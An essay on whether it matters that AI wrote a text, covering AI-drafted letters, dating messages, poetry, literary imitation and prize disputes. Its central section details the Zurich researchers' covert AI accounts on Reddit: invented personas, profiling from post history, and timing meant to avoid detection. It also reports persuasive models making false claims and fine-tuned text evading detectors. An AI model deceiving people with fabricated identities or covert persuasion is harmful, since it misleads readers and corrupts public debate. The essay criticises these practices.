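Someone who cares only about the recipient's feelings may do best to use a model and not say so. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, readers rated a chatbot's replies to patients as more empathic than real doctors' replies, and they rated replies as more empathic when they believed a doctor had written them. They gave the highest ratings to the chatbot's replies under a doctor's name. If the same holds between friends, disclosing the use of a model makes the recipient feel slightly worse.

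But the comfort doesn't seem to require the deception. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people felt equally heard by an AI and by a human when both replies were accurately labelled. A person who wants well-worded sympathy can ask a chatbot for it and know what they are getting. However, participants in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* preferred to turn to a person.

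A kind letter may comfort a widow whoever wrote it. But she may also use it to decide which friend to call when she needs help, and if an AI model wrote it, she may choose badly. Who wrote the letter matters less if it comes from a former colleague she never expects to see again. The participants in Hass's experiments seem to have sensed this, since they felt less guilty about deceiving acquaintances.

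### Finding the words for a feeling

The best defence of AI in private letters is that some people struggle to put their feelings into writing. Tai and Claessens both told ABC News that AI could be acceptable for people with a disability such as dyslexia, or for couples who don't share a native language. Recipients appear to make similar allowances. Zhu and Molnar summarise an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an AI-assisted apology less authentic and were less willing to forgive its sender. These effects were smaller when the AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar.

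A woman with dyslexia might tell a model how her husband sat up with her father in hospital, and that she has never thanked him properly. If the model only fixes the spelling and puts the sentences in order, her husband learns what she noticed and how she feels about it. If she instead asks for "something romantic for our anniversary", the model has to choose what she is grateful for. She might agree with every line, but, as discussed earlier, endorsing a sentence is much easier than thinking of it.

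A letter drafted by a model can express a real feeling and still mislead the reader about the sender's personality. A shy man who is in love might choose a draft because its jokes make him sound relaxed, and the woman who reads it may be falling for the model's wit. The more drafts he rejects because they don't say what he means, the more the final letter reflects him. But the experiment described earlier, in which people edited a model's vows and apologies, suggests that it may still reflect him less than he believes.

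The recipient can't tell from the letter alone whether the sender has the feelings it describes. The sender can often remove this doubt by saying what help they had. For wedding vows, Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB, who worked with Tai, suggests not using AI if you wouldn't be comfortable telling your partner about it. This test works well for a man who wants to seem more thoughtful than he is, but it is too strict for someone who fears, with some reason, that admitting to AI help will make a sincere letter look lazy. A husband who has known about his wife's dyslexia for years, however, is unlikely to mind that she had AI correct her letter.

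### Messages between people who have not met

People on dating sites judge strangers by their messages, usually with no earlier writing to compare. Some started using AI on these sites soon after ChatGPT appeared. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, cites a survey by the security company McAfee in which 31 percent of adults were using AI in their dating profiles or planned to. The figure does not cover conversations.

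Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman studied self-descriptions from dating, home-hosting and job profiles in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023). Readers were hardly better than chance at telling which ones a model had written. They tended to treat first-person phrasing and talk of family as signs of a human author, but a model can produce both. Detection has improved a great deal since then, but the dating profile in Zhu and Molnar's second experiment suggests that better detection helps little, because readers who aren't told about AI don't think to check.

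Some recipients find out that AI was involved in their love letters. The Daily Dot's *Woman Gets Love Letters From Her Date* (2026) reports on a Reddit user who noticed this in letters from a man she was seeing, and on the argument that followed over whether such messages can be genuine. One anecdote can't show how often this happens or how such relationships end.

How long a false impression lasts should depend on which trait it concerns. Suppose a man's messages lead Nora to believe, at odds of 3 to 1, that he is witty. She thinks a witty man has a 0.2 chance of being dull company at dinner, and a dull man a 0.8 chance. If he is dull company, her odds fall to a quarter of what they were, or 3 to 4, so one evening has more than undone the messages' effect. But the messages may also affect how she judges the evening. If she likes them so much that she blames his dullness on nerves, and so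 gives even a witty man a 0.5 chance of being dull on a first date, her odds fall only to about 1.9 to 1.

She learns much less at dinner about whether he is patient in a quarrel or would admit to a mistake. If patient and impatient men behave alike on a first date, she learns nothing about his patience from the evening, and she may go on believing his messages until their first real quarrel, by which time she may have moved in with him.

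Couples also keep texting after they meet. The person who had ChatGPT write every text to a boyfriend gave him new reasons each day to think his partner was considerate, alongside whatever he learned when they were together. He might have put any difference between the texts and his partner's behaviour in person down to shyness, because many people are more forthcoming in writing. If they quarrelled by text, ChatGPT could have written those messages too, so he might have had to wait for a face-to-face argument to find out how his partner behaves in one.

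## The University of Zurich's invented speakers on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, members of a Reddit forum argued about politics with invented people. By contrast, the person who had ChatGPT write every text to a boyfriend was someone he could meet.

The forum, r/changemyview, is on the discussion site Reddit and has about 3.8 million members. Somebody posts an opinion they are willing to reconsider, and others try to change their mind. Every direct reply must challenge the opinion in some way, and a poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". The forum bans bots and undisclosed AI text.

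On 26 April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview told members that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments there to test whether they changed people's views (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). The researchers had informed the moderators only after finishing the experiment. The moderators counted about 1,700 comments, but the archive they later released holds 1,532.

Many of the comments included a life story, and 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes several. One account wrote as a man who had been a victim of statutory rape at 15 and was tired of hearing that male victims deserve equal time. Another criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man". A third wrote as a worker at a domestic violence shelter who had seen talk of "men vs women" hurt vulnerable people. *Unauthorized Experiment on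 CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) quotes a comment written as a centrist whose wife's family came from El Salvador and mostly wants strict immigration control.

Willison also quotes the researchers' planned instructions to the model, which forbade lying about "facts and real events" but allowed it to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". Under these instructions, the speaker's life counted as presentation rather than fact. But a reader of the immigration comment would have taken the details about the wife's family as evidence.

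One moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts broke Reddit's rule against impersonation (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The accounts did not use any real person's name, and neither did "keffo", the invented schoolgirl on Usenet.

### How the researchers produced the replies and scored them

The researchers described their method in an unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software skipped posts that required knowledge of anything after 2023 and randomly assigned each of the rest to one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the models received only the post. For a personalised one, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. For a "community-aligned" reply, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o they had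 trained further on comments that had won deltas.

The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a model compared them in pairs, knockout-style, to pick a winner. A researcher read every comment before it was posted to check that it was not harmful. An account posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes, so that the speed would not look suspicious. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the prompt for guessing users' traits included the false claim that these users had given informed consent.

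The draft gives results for 478 posts.

| Kind of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members' direct replies | 3% | 2–3% |

On these figures, the accounts succeeded three to six times as often as people. If anything, the human figure is too high, because it counts a reply as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion below it.

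The average for human replies is a low standard, though, because it includes one-line jokes and half-hearted objections. For stronger evidence, the draft also compares the accounts with individual members who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. Among those who had also won at least 30 deltas before then, only about one in fifty had a higher success rate than the personalised replies.

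The researchers had replied to 1,061 posts and dropped more than half because the posters later deleted them. If people tend to delete a post when the replies annoy them, the remaining posts overstate the accounts' success. But deletions can't account for the whole gap. Assuming the three groups were about equal in size, the accounts won about 70 deltas on the 478 remaining posts. Even if they had won none on the deleted posts, their rate would be between 6 and 7 percent, still more than double the human rate.

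A more serious objection, from Willison, is that the accounts had an advantage over honest members because they could invent whatever experience suited the argument. The experiment may have shown that writers who invent their experiences are more persuasive than those who don't, whether they are people or machines. To find out, the researchers would have needed a fourth group of replies, from a model that was not allowed to invent anything.

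The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) also notes that the comparison with other members assumes none of them were using AI to improve their arguments. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, add that some of the posters whom the accounts persuaded may have been bots themselves. A delta records only what a poster said at the time, and one of Retraction Watch's readers doubted that these changes of mind often carry over into people's daily lives.

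The Zurich draft's comparison can't establish its conclusion, but it is quite plausible that a model can out-argue most people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the top performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters (four of them world champions), and found that AI was the most persuasive.

### Whether anyone noticed

The draft reports that no forum member ever suggested that AI had written the comments, and presents this as a sign that such accounts could blend into a community undetected. But the forum's Rule 3 restricts accusations of bad faith, and the moderators had to assure members that discussing the fake accounts wouldn't break it. Some members may therefore have had suspicions they didn't voice.

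The researchers told Ho (2025), for the Washington Post report *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, that they had started with 34 accounts and that Reddit had "shadow-banned" 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else. The behaviour of new accounts could have triggered the bans, so they don't show that Reddit recognised the prose as AI-written. The other 13 accounts kept posting for months. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the text was undetectable in the weak sense to readers who were not looking for AI writing. The strong sense does not apply, because the invented speakers had no earlier writing to compare it with.

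### The paper, the accounts and the university

A Zurich ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies on reducing political polarisation. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

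The researchers defended the deception as necessary, saying that people would have behaved differently had they known and that a propagandist would not warn anyone. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on people without their consent. They asked the university to prevent publication. The university said that it had no power to do so, that the project had produced important insights, and that the risks were minimal. However, it gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

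Within days of the announcement, Reddit banned all the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. They withdrew public access to the draft, though Retraction Watch had kept a copy. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that they later issued a "full and deeply felt apology". The university told Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment. The researchers' names have not become public, and one of them told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

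Because the paper never appeared, no journal's reviewers examined the analysis. The comments themselves remain available, and other researchers have studied them.

### Argument, experience, fit and apparent disinterest

A poster who awarded a delta may have been responding to a comment's reasons, the experience its speaker claimed, how well it suited the poster personally, or the impression that a fellow member with nothing to gain had taken the trouble to reply. The experiment varied only the personal fit separately from the other factors.

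Tailoring replies to the reader made little difference. Personalised replies won deltas 18 percent of the time and generic ones 17 percent, a gap that chance could easily produce. A much larger study had a similar result. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues and measured how far people's agreement moved on a scale of 0 to 100. A typical conversation moved people by about 9 points, and telling the model about the person added 0.4 points on average. Some earlier work found a larger benefit from personalisation, so the question is still open. The Reddit replies may also have been tailored to wrong guesses about users, since models infer traits from posts imperfectly.

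The best evidence for the content view comes from the strategies that worked in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. They gave the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experience. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to moral values and deep canvassing did worse than that plain instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points. In the conversations they followed up, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

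*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on separate experiments with voters, describes the same pattern. Chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy rather than a candidate's personality, and when they gave specific evidence or examples. So people who changed their minds were apparently responding largely to what the text said. However, Hackenburg and colleagues did not set the number of claims directly, and a model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or write more.

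The Zurich accounts also used plenty of evidence. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify all 1,532 comments in the archive. Of these, 75 percent referred to outside sources, 65 percent claimed direct experience, and 43 percent claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an ethnic group. Only 4 percent mentioned formal credentials. In earlier studies of human counter-arguments on the same forum, most comments claimed no authority, and the rest relied more on experience than on outside sources. The accounts therefore used both more often than the people in those studies did.

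These counts can't show which of the two persuaded anybody, because Jaidka and Ahmed did not link them to the deltas. Even if comments with life stories had won more deltas, the thread's subject might have been the reason. A model is more likely to invent a past for a thread about sexual violence than for one about the price of roast chicken, and posters in the two kinds of thread may differ in how readily they change their minds.

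Sounding like a regular member does not seem to have helped. The community-aligned replies came from a model that had learned from the forum's winning comments, and they did about half as well as the others. But seeming disinterested depends on more than style. The invented people quoted above mostly argue against the side one would expect them to take: a male victim plays down the claims of male victims, a Black man criticises Black Lives Matter, and a family of immigrants wants stricter border control. Readers usually give extra weight to people who speak against their own apparent interest, because it is hard to see why they would do so unless they believed what they said. Aristotle advised speakers to seem credible through the speech itself, and a speaker whose identity is invented for each argument can always do that.

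That appearance can be strong evidence. Suppose a reader wonders whether a protest movement has lost touch with the people it speaks for. If it has, one in five of those people would say so on a forum, and if it hasn't, one in fifty would. Hearing it from one of them should then multiply the reader's odds by ten. But the Zurich system argued against whatever the poster believed, so it would have produced the same disillusioned member of the group in either case. The comment's apparent source should therefore not have changed the reader's odds, though any reasons in it that the reader could check would still count.

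### Why a sound argument does not make the motive irrelevant

A Retraction Watch reader bluntly expressed the content view, asking why it matters that an AI wrote something if the words had an effect, especially since everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym. That is fair for something anyone can check, like the Collatz number, but few political arguments can be checked that way. A reader who knows what the persuader wants can better judge what may be missing from an argument.

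Suppose that economists have published ten careful studies of rent control. Seven find that it does harm and three find that it helps. A commenter accurately describes only the three favourable studies, and the conclusion that rent control helps follows well enough from them. The chance of picking exactly those three at random is 1 in 120, so a reader who takes them for a fair sample will think nearly all the research favours rent control. A reader who knows that the commenter set out to defend rent control learns only that at least three favourable studies exist, and will ask about the others.

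Members of r/changemyview need less warning than most readers to expect one-sided evidence, because the subreddit's rules require every direct reply to disagree with the poster. But they do not expect a commenter to invent a person and present that person's experience as evidence.

The second difficulty is that readers can't check everything. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but that whatever made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. In the most persuasive combinations they tested, the model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and six or seven of them (30 percent) were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes, which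 is too little time to look up 22 claims.

The false claims do not seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of false claims had no measurable effect on persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. The false claims look like a side effect of asking for a lot of evidence quickly. That is mildly reassuring about the models, but it doesn't help the listener, who leaves the conversation with half a dozen false beliefs and no way of telling which they are. Knowing that the speaker was trying to win is one of the few reasons the listener has to check.

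A personal history is even harder to check than a statistic. Readers could not look up what the shelter worker had seen, so they had to take it as testimony. Alpert and Adams point out that when a human tries to persuade us, we can ask what they want and decide whether to trust them. A human can lie in reply, and may get away with it on a pseudonymous forum. But a member who questioned the shelter worker would hope to reach the person who had made the claim, and here any answer would have been invented too.

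Invented speakers can also mislead readers about how many people hold a view. Suppose that anyone who has thought about a question has a 60 percent chance of being right. If five people reach the same answer independently, the odds that they are right are 1.5 to the fifth power, or nearly 8 to 1. If one person runs all five accounts, the odds are still only 1.5 to 1, though the reader sees the same five comments.

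The Zurich accounts hardly ever did this within a discussion, since their 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads. The researchers say the comments were also a tiny share of the forum's roughly 7,000 daily posts. Regular readers could still have formed a wrong idea of what Black men or abuse survivors tend to think. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, includes the groups the accounts misrepresented among those harmed. One Retraction Watch reader asked whether a model's "single Black parent" reflects actual single Black parents or a mixture of stereotypes, and expected to become impossible to persuade if such accounts were common. If others reacted that way, people with real experiences would find it harder to convince anyone, much as honest applicants on Freelancer.com got less credit for letters they had written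 themselves.

### Policy messages with an AI label

If readers discount an argument when they know that a machine wrote it, labelling it as AI-written should make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o had written all the messages, and the researchers had corrected any factual errors. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it.

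The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points out of 100 on average, and the label made no significant difference. Support rose 1.0 point less among readers who saw the AI label than among those who saw the human one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more. It rose 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label. The label also did not change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it. About 95 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it, so these results were not due to people overlooking it.

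The result is strong evidence for the content view, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect, since a loss of 2.9 points would be almost a third of the message's influence. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who had not believed their label, the gap between AI and human authors grew to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants responded less to a message labelled as AI than to one labelled as human.

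Other experiments have found that labelling an argument as AI-written lowers people's opinion of it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged labelled arguments much less persuasive than the same arguments under a human name, especially an expert's. The experiments may disagree partly because they measured different things. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's opinion of a message is a poor guide to whether it changes their minds, so someone may call an AI's argument weak and still move towards its conclusion.

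Gallegos and colleagues also chose conditions that suited their messages. Few people had firm views on the four policies, and the messages relied on evidence and expert opinion. They expect a larger penalty if models write more personal, human-sounding appeals, as the Zurich accounts had done. They thought such appeals were perhaps unlikely where the law required a label, but the Zurich accounts had no label.

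An AI label is also a poor test of whether motive matters, because it doesn't identify who wanted the message written. A campaign group and a curious student could publish the same text with the same label. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, suggests that arguments people tune out from a human may seem more credible from AI. If that is because a machine appears to have no stake in the matter, the label gives readers a false impression, since someone with a stake may have written the prompt. Gallegos and colleagues did not test a label that also named who the message was for, such as "written by AI for the landlords' association".

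A policy argument, such as the case for paying student athletes, doesn't depend on who makes it, so readers who learn from a label that a model wrote it have no reason to discount it. The Zurich comments often did depend on who the speaker claimed to be. To find out how much, an experimenter could collect comments containing true personal stories, have a model write matching comments, some with invented stories and some with none, and tell a randomly chosen group of readers which stories were true. If the readers were volunteers who had agreed to be misled for a time, the experiment would avoid the deception that the Reddit users objected to.

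No one has measured the effect of labeling such comments, so it can only be inferred, but the reasoning is fairly clear. Readers who saw a label on the immigration comment would know that there was no wife and no family from El Salvador. They would be left with the claim that some immigrants want strict immigration control, for which an opinion poll would be a better source.

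## Poems and fiction judged without the author's name

A novelist who writes in the voice of a shelter worker doesn't deceive readers, because they know the narrator is made up. They seldom have to decide whether to believe the author, and what they want from the book is mostly on the page. If the content view holds anywhere, it should hold for fiction and poetry. Readers should be able to judge a poem just as well without knowing who wrote it, and finding out should not change their verdict.

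Porter and Machery published an early test of whether readers can tell AI poems from human ones in 2024. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, they had ChatGPT-3.5 imitate poets from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath. Each of 1,634 people then read ten poems, five by one of these poets and five imitations of the same poet, and guessed which were which. They did slightly worse than chance, according to Davis's *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). People who saw no difference would have been right about half the time, so these readers probably noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

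In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems for qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who knew nothing about who wrote the poems rated the machine's above the famous poets'. According to Nature Asia, the researchers' explanation is that the machine's poems were plainer and easier to understand. Readers expected to prefer human poems, so they assumed the ones they liked were written by humans.

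As his title suggests, Davis has a low opinion of the machine's poems. If he is right, the ratings mainly measured how easy a poem is to like on a first reading. Someone who first reads a T. S. Eliot poem in an experiment has little chance to discover what people value in it when they reread it. The test is therefore better evidence about quick reading than about poetry, and the model it used is long out of date.

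### Machines trained on one novelist

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) set a harder test. It recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, and paid them $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each author, the writers got 20 sample passages, a description of the style, and an outline of a real passage to recreate without seeing it. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a second paper on the same writers and task, prints the outline for Ottessa Moshfegh, in which the narrator has lost a friend in the September 11 attacks and keeps watching the footage, admiring a woman who leaps from the North Tower.

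GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions. For 30 living authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training a separate copy further on each author's books. They bought the books, cut them into passages and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They then trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose, leaving out the passage it would later have to recreate.

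The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage or, when shown the original, the one closer to the author's style. The writers never judged their own work.

| Judges and question | Chose the machine, instructions only | Chose the machine, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
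| Writers: closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| Writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer in style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

The paper reports these results mainly as odds ratios, which can make the preferences look stronger than they were. When writers compared passages on style, they chose the fine-tuned machine's a little less than three times as often as the person's (74 to 26, or about 2.85). The odds ratio is 8.16, roughly the square of 2.85, because it divides the odds of choosing the machine's passage by the odds of choosing the human one (26 to 74). The first column of the table comes from undoing this squaring.

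In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's paper, experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 percent of cases when the machine had only instructions, and the machine's passage in 62 percent after fine-tuning. A majority of three judges decided each case, which makes these figures more one-sided than the judges' separate choices. For example, if each judge independently picks the human passage 73 percent of the time, a majority will pick it about 82 percent of the time.

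Fine-tuning also made the AI passages much harder to detect. Pangram flagged 97 percent of the passages written from instructions but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones (one in 30). GPTZero flagged 91 percent of the first group and none of the second. Neither flagged any human passage. Among the passages written from instructions, the writers were less likely to choose the ones Pangram scored as more machine-like, partly because these contained more clichés. The general readers didn't mind the clichés. The writers apparently disliked some of the same habits that the software detected, and fine-tuning largely removed them.

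This is the best evidence that readers of a short literary passage can get what they want without a human author. The writers had a professional interest in preferring human work, but they still chose the fine-tuned model's passages more often than not. The general readers were less consistent and hardly agreed with one another about which passage was better, so their 70 percent figure describes a tendency across many people with different tastes.

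The contest was uneven, though, because the fine-tuned models had trained on everything their author had published, while the writers had 20 excerpts. Both were imitating somebody else, so the experiment can't show how either would do with a subject of their own. If readers sensed a bleak and funny mind behind a good imitation of Moshfegh, they may not have been entirely wrong, because the model had learned its style from her writing. The 450-word pieces were also too short to test a plot, or a character who changes over 300 pages.

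Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz in The New York Times as independent support. More than 86,000 readers compared human and machine passages, and 54 percent preferred the machine's. With so many readers, chance in who took part matters very little. The result depends much more on which passages the editors chose, and might have been quite different with weaker or stronger human ones. Still, it suggests that ordinary readers have no strong preference for human prose when they aren't told which passage is human.

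### After the authors are revealed

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers, who learned that they had preferred machine-written passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell high-quality machine writing from human writing. Some now saw the purpose of writing more in the process and the intention behind it than in the quality of the result.

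Until recently, nobody could produce a passage of that quality without a practised writer's attention, so readers had no reason to ask whether they valued the quality or the attention. The writers changed their standard only after a machine had met the old one. The interviews can't show whether they had discovered that they also cared about the attention or had invented that concern to console themselves.

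Labels give a cleaner test because the experimenter can change the label without changing the text. In their second experiment, Porter and Machery told some people that a human had written the poems and others that an AI had, whether or not this was true. The group with the AI label rated the poems lower on 13 of the 14 qualities.

Some of the drop in ratings is surely prejudice, since a label can't alter a poem's rhythm. When ratings fall on nearly everything, readers seem to be marking down the whole poem, not just the qualities for which its origin might matter. Origin can matter to originality, because a line that is a discovery for one writer may be a commonplace for another. The label is also highly relevant to emotion if that means the emotion somebody put into the poem, but irrelevant if it means the emotion the poem stirs in the reader.

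A middle explanation is that a reader who expects little from a machine may not look hard for a second meaning, and so will not find one. This is the reverse of Schwitzgebel's "evidence about evidence", where knowing that an expert chose the words gives a reader reason to make an effort. Reading less closely is sensible for someone with 500 submissions to read, but it also makes low expectations self-confirming.

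A third label would help separate prejudice against machines from an interest in the author. An experimenter could tell some readers that a widower wrote a poem of grief, others that a poet who had lost nobody wrote it to order, and others that a model wrote it. Readers who care about lived experience should mark down the last two about equally for sincerity, while those who only dislike machines should mark down just the last. In Givi and colleagues' experiments on personal messages, participants who imagined being the sender felt as guilty about secret help from a friend as about secret help from a machine. That gives some reason to expect readers to mark down both poems, though the participants were not judging poems.

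### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The 2026 dispute over this prize, mentioned earlier for *Granta*'s question to Claude, shows what people do when the text doesn't give them enough evidence. The contest attracted 7,806 entries. The Free Press (2026) reports that readers and then a jury of five reduced them to 200, then 25, and finally five regional winners. *Granta* published the winning stories on 12 May. Jamir Nazir of Trinidad won the Caribbean region with "The Serpent in the Grove", about a man who has tried and failed to kill his wife after becoming infatuated with another woman.

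The accusation began, according to Scroll.in, when the writer and researcher Nabeel S. Qureshi picked out passages that seemed typical of ChatGPT. Somebody then ran all the winning stories since 2012 through Pangram, which found at least some AI use in Nazir's story and in stories by two other writers. In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, Kejera (2026) objects that this was done without the writers' express permission, and that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English. The second objection applies more strongly to the detectors of 2023 than to current ones, though detectors are still wrong most often when they report partial AI use.

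*Granta*'s publisher responded first, pointing out in *Rausing Statement* (Rausing, 2026) that the magazine's editors had no part in choosing the stories or the jury. Claude had judged the story "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but had also found passages that didn't fit the pattern, including a morning greeting and some writing about agriculture. Nazir insisted that the story was his own. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that Kevin Jared Hosein, who had won the same regional prize in 2015, was furious with the Commonwealth Foundation for standing by Nazir.

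The Foundation, which runs the prize, spent a month on a review. Its director-general, Farook, says in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that it used no AI tools, because of concerns about ownership and consent and because such tools can't be conclusive on their own. The Foundation questioned the five winners about how they had worked, examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. It was then "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Shortly afterwards Nazir won the overall prize, and the jury's chair, the novelist Louise Doughty, called his story "original, poetic and deeply moving" (Commonwealth Foundation, *Revisit the 2026 prize*). *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026).

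The Foundation has a better kind of evidence than a reader's hunch, since drafts and notes can show how a story developed. A determined cheat could fake them, but five interviews and a month of questions make that harder. Farook's statement describes the drafts without reproducing them, so people outside the Foundation have to take its word. Doing so is reasonable, but anyone who distrusted the Foundation in May had little new reason to trust it in June.

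What interests me least and the public most in such cases is who was right.

The Foundation's choice of what to investigate bears more directly on the content view. Doughty praised the story, and that praise would have been equally true of a machine's story with the same words. The Foundation still treated authorship as relevant when critics raised it, and asked for drafts, because the prize gives a writer money and a start in publishing, and a jury that chooses the best text is also using it to choose a person.

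The trustees of the Caine Prize for African Writing opened a similar review of Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza's winning story, *The Blue Fighter*, on 11 October 2026. They confirmed the award a month later in a statement on the prize's *Press* page. Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review* (2026) reports that the review found "no evidence" of generative AI use, a more cautious finding than the Commonwealth Foundation's.

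### A poem about bread

Critics and philosophers argued about authors long before language models, and people now borrow their arguments for both sides. Suppose a man named Paul asks a model for a short poem of grief and publishes this one under his own name:

> I still buy the bread you liked.
> It is hard by Thursday.
> I eat it anyway.

W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued in *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946) that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a literary work. They said we should judge a poem as we judge a pudding or a machine, only by whether it works. In their view, readers should attribute a poem's thoughts to a dramatic speaker, and to the author only by biographical inference.

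On this account, the bread poem is as good after the discovery as before. Its speaker is still grieving, because the speaker was never Paul. But it doesn't follow that the poem tells us anything about Paul, or that he may let people think it does. A widow who writes to him because he seems to know what she is going through is inferring something about his life from the poem. Wimsatt and Beardsley warn against mistaking that inference for criticism, but they don't say that its truth is unimportant to her.

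They also assumed that somebody had made the poem, agreeing that its words "come out of a head, not out of a hat". In *Against Theory* (1982), Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined a wave that leaves a stanza of Wordsworth on the sand, and argued that marks made by accident only resemble words. If they are right, text that nobody meant cannot be a poem. But a model is unlike the wave because it learned its patterns from millions of people who meant what they wrote, and Paul chose to publish the result. Readers can therefore go on treating it as English.

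Roland Barthes went further in *The Death of the Author* (1967). He described a text as a tissue of quotations from across culture, which the writer can only mix and which come together in the reader. This is close to literally how a model writes. On this view, the widow may find her own marriage in the bread, and neither Paul nor the software company can tell her she has misread it. But that doesn't mean Paul deserves the credit. Barthes wanted to remove the author's authority over what a text means, while Paul is trying to claim an author's standing by signing a machine's poem in order to be admired.

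Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that it matters whether a painting is a forgery even if nobody can yet see the difference. Knowing that one of two pictures is a fake gives us reason to think we could learn to see a difference, and changes how we look at them now. Han van Meegeren's fake Vermeers fooled experts in the 1930s, but became easy to recognise once people could study them as a group.

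Machine prose has had a similar history, since people who often use models have learned to notice features that others miss. So the news about Paul's poem is a good reason to reread it, and perhaps to notice that many machine poems center on a small domestic object, but it doesn't justify assuming before rereading it that the poem is bad.

Goodman himself recognized a limit to this argument. There is always more to see in a painting, but any correctly spelled copy of Gray's *Elegy* is the *Elegy*, so nobody can forge it. If a bereaved man had written the same three lines, readers could not tell his poem from the machine's, however closely they looked. But Goodman noted that people can fake the origin of a new piece, for example by falsely attributing a composition to Haydn. Paul did the same when he presented the machine's poem as his own.

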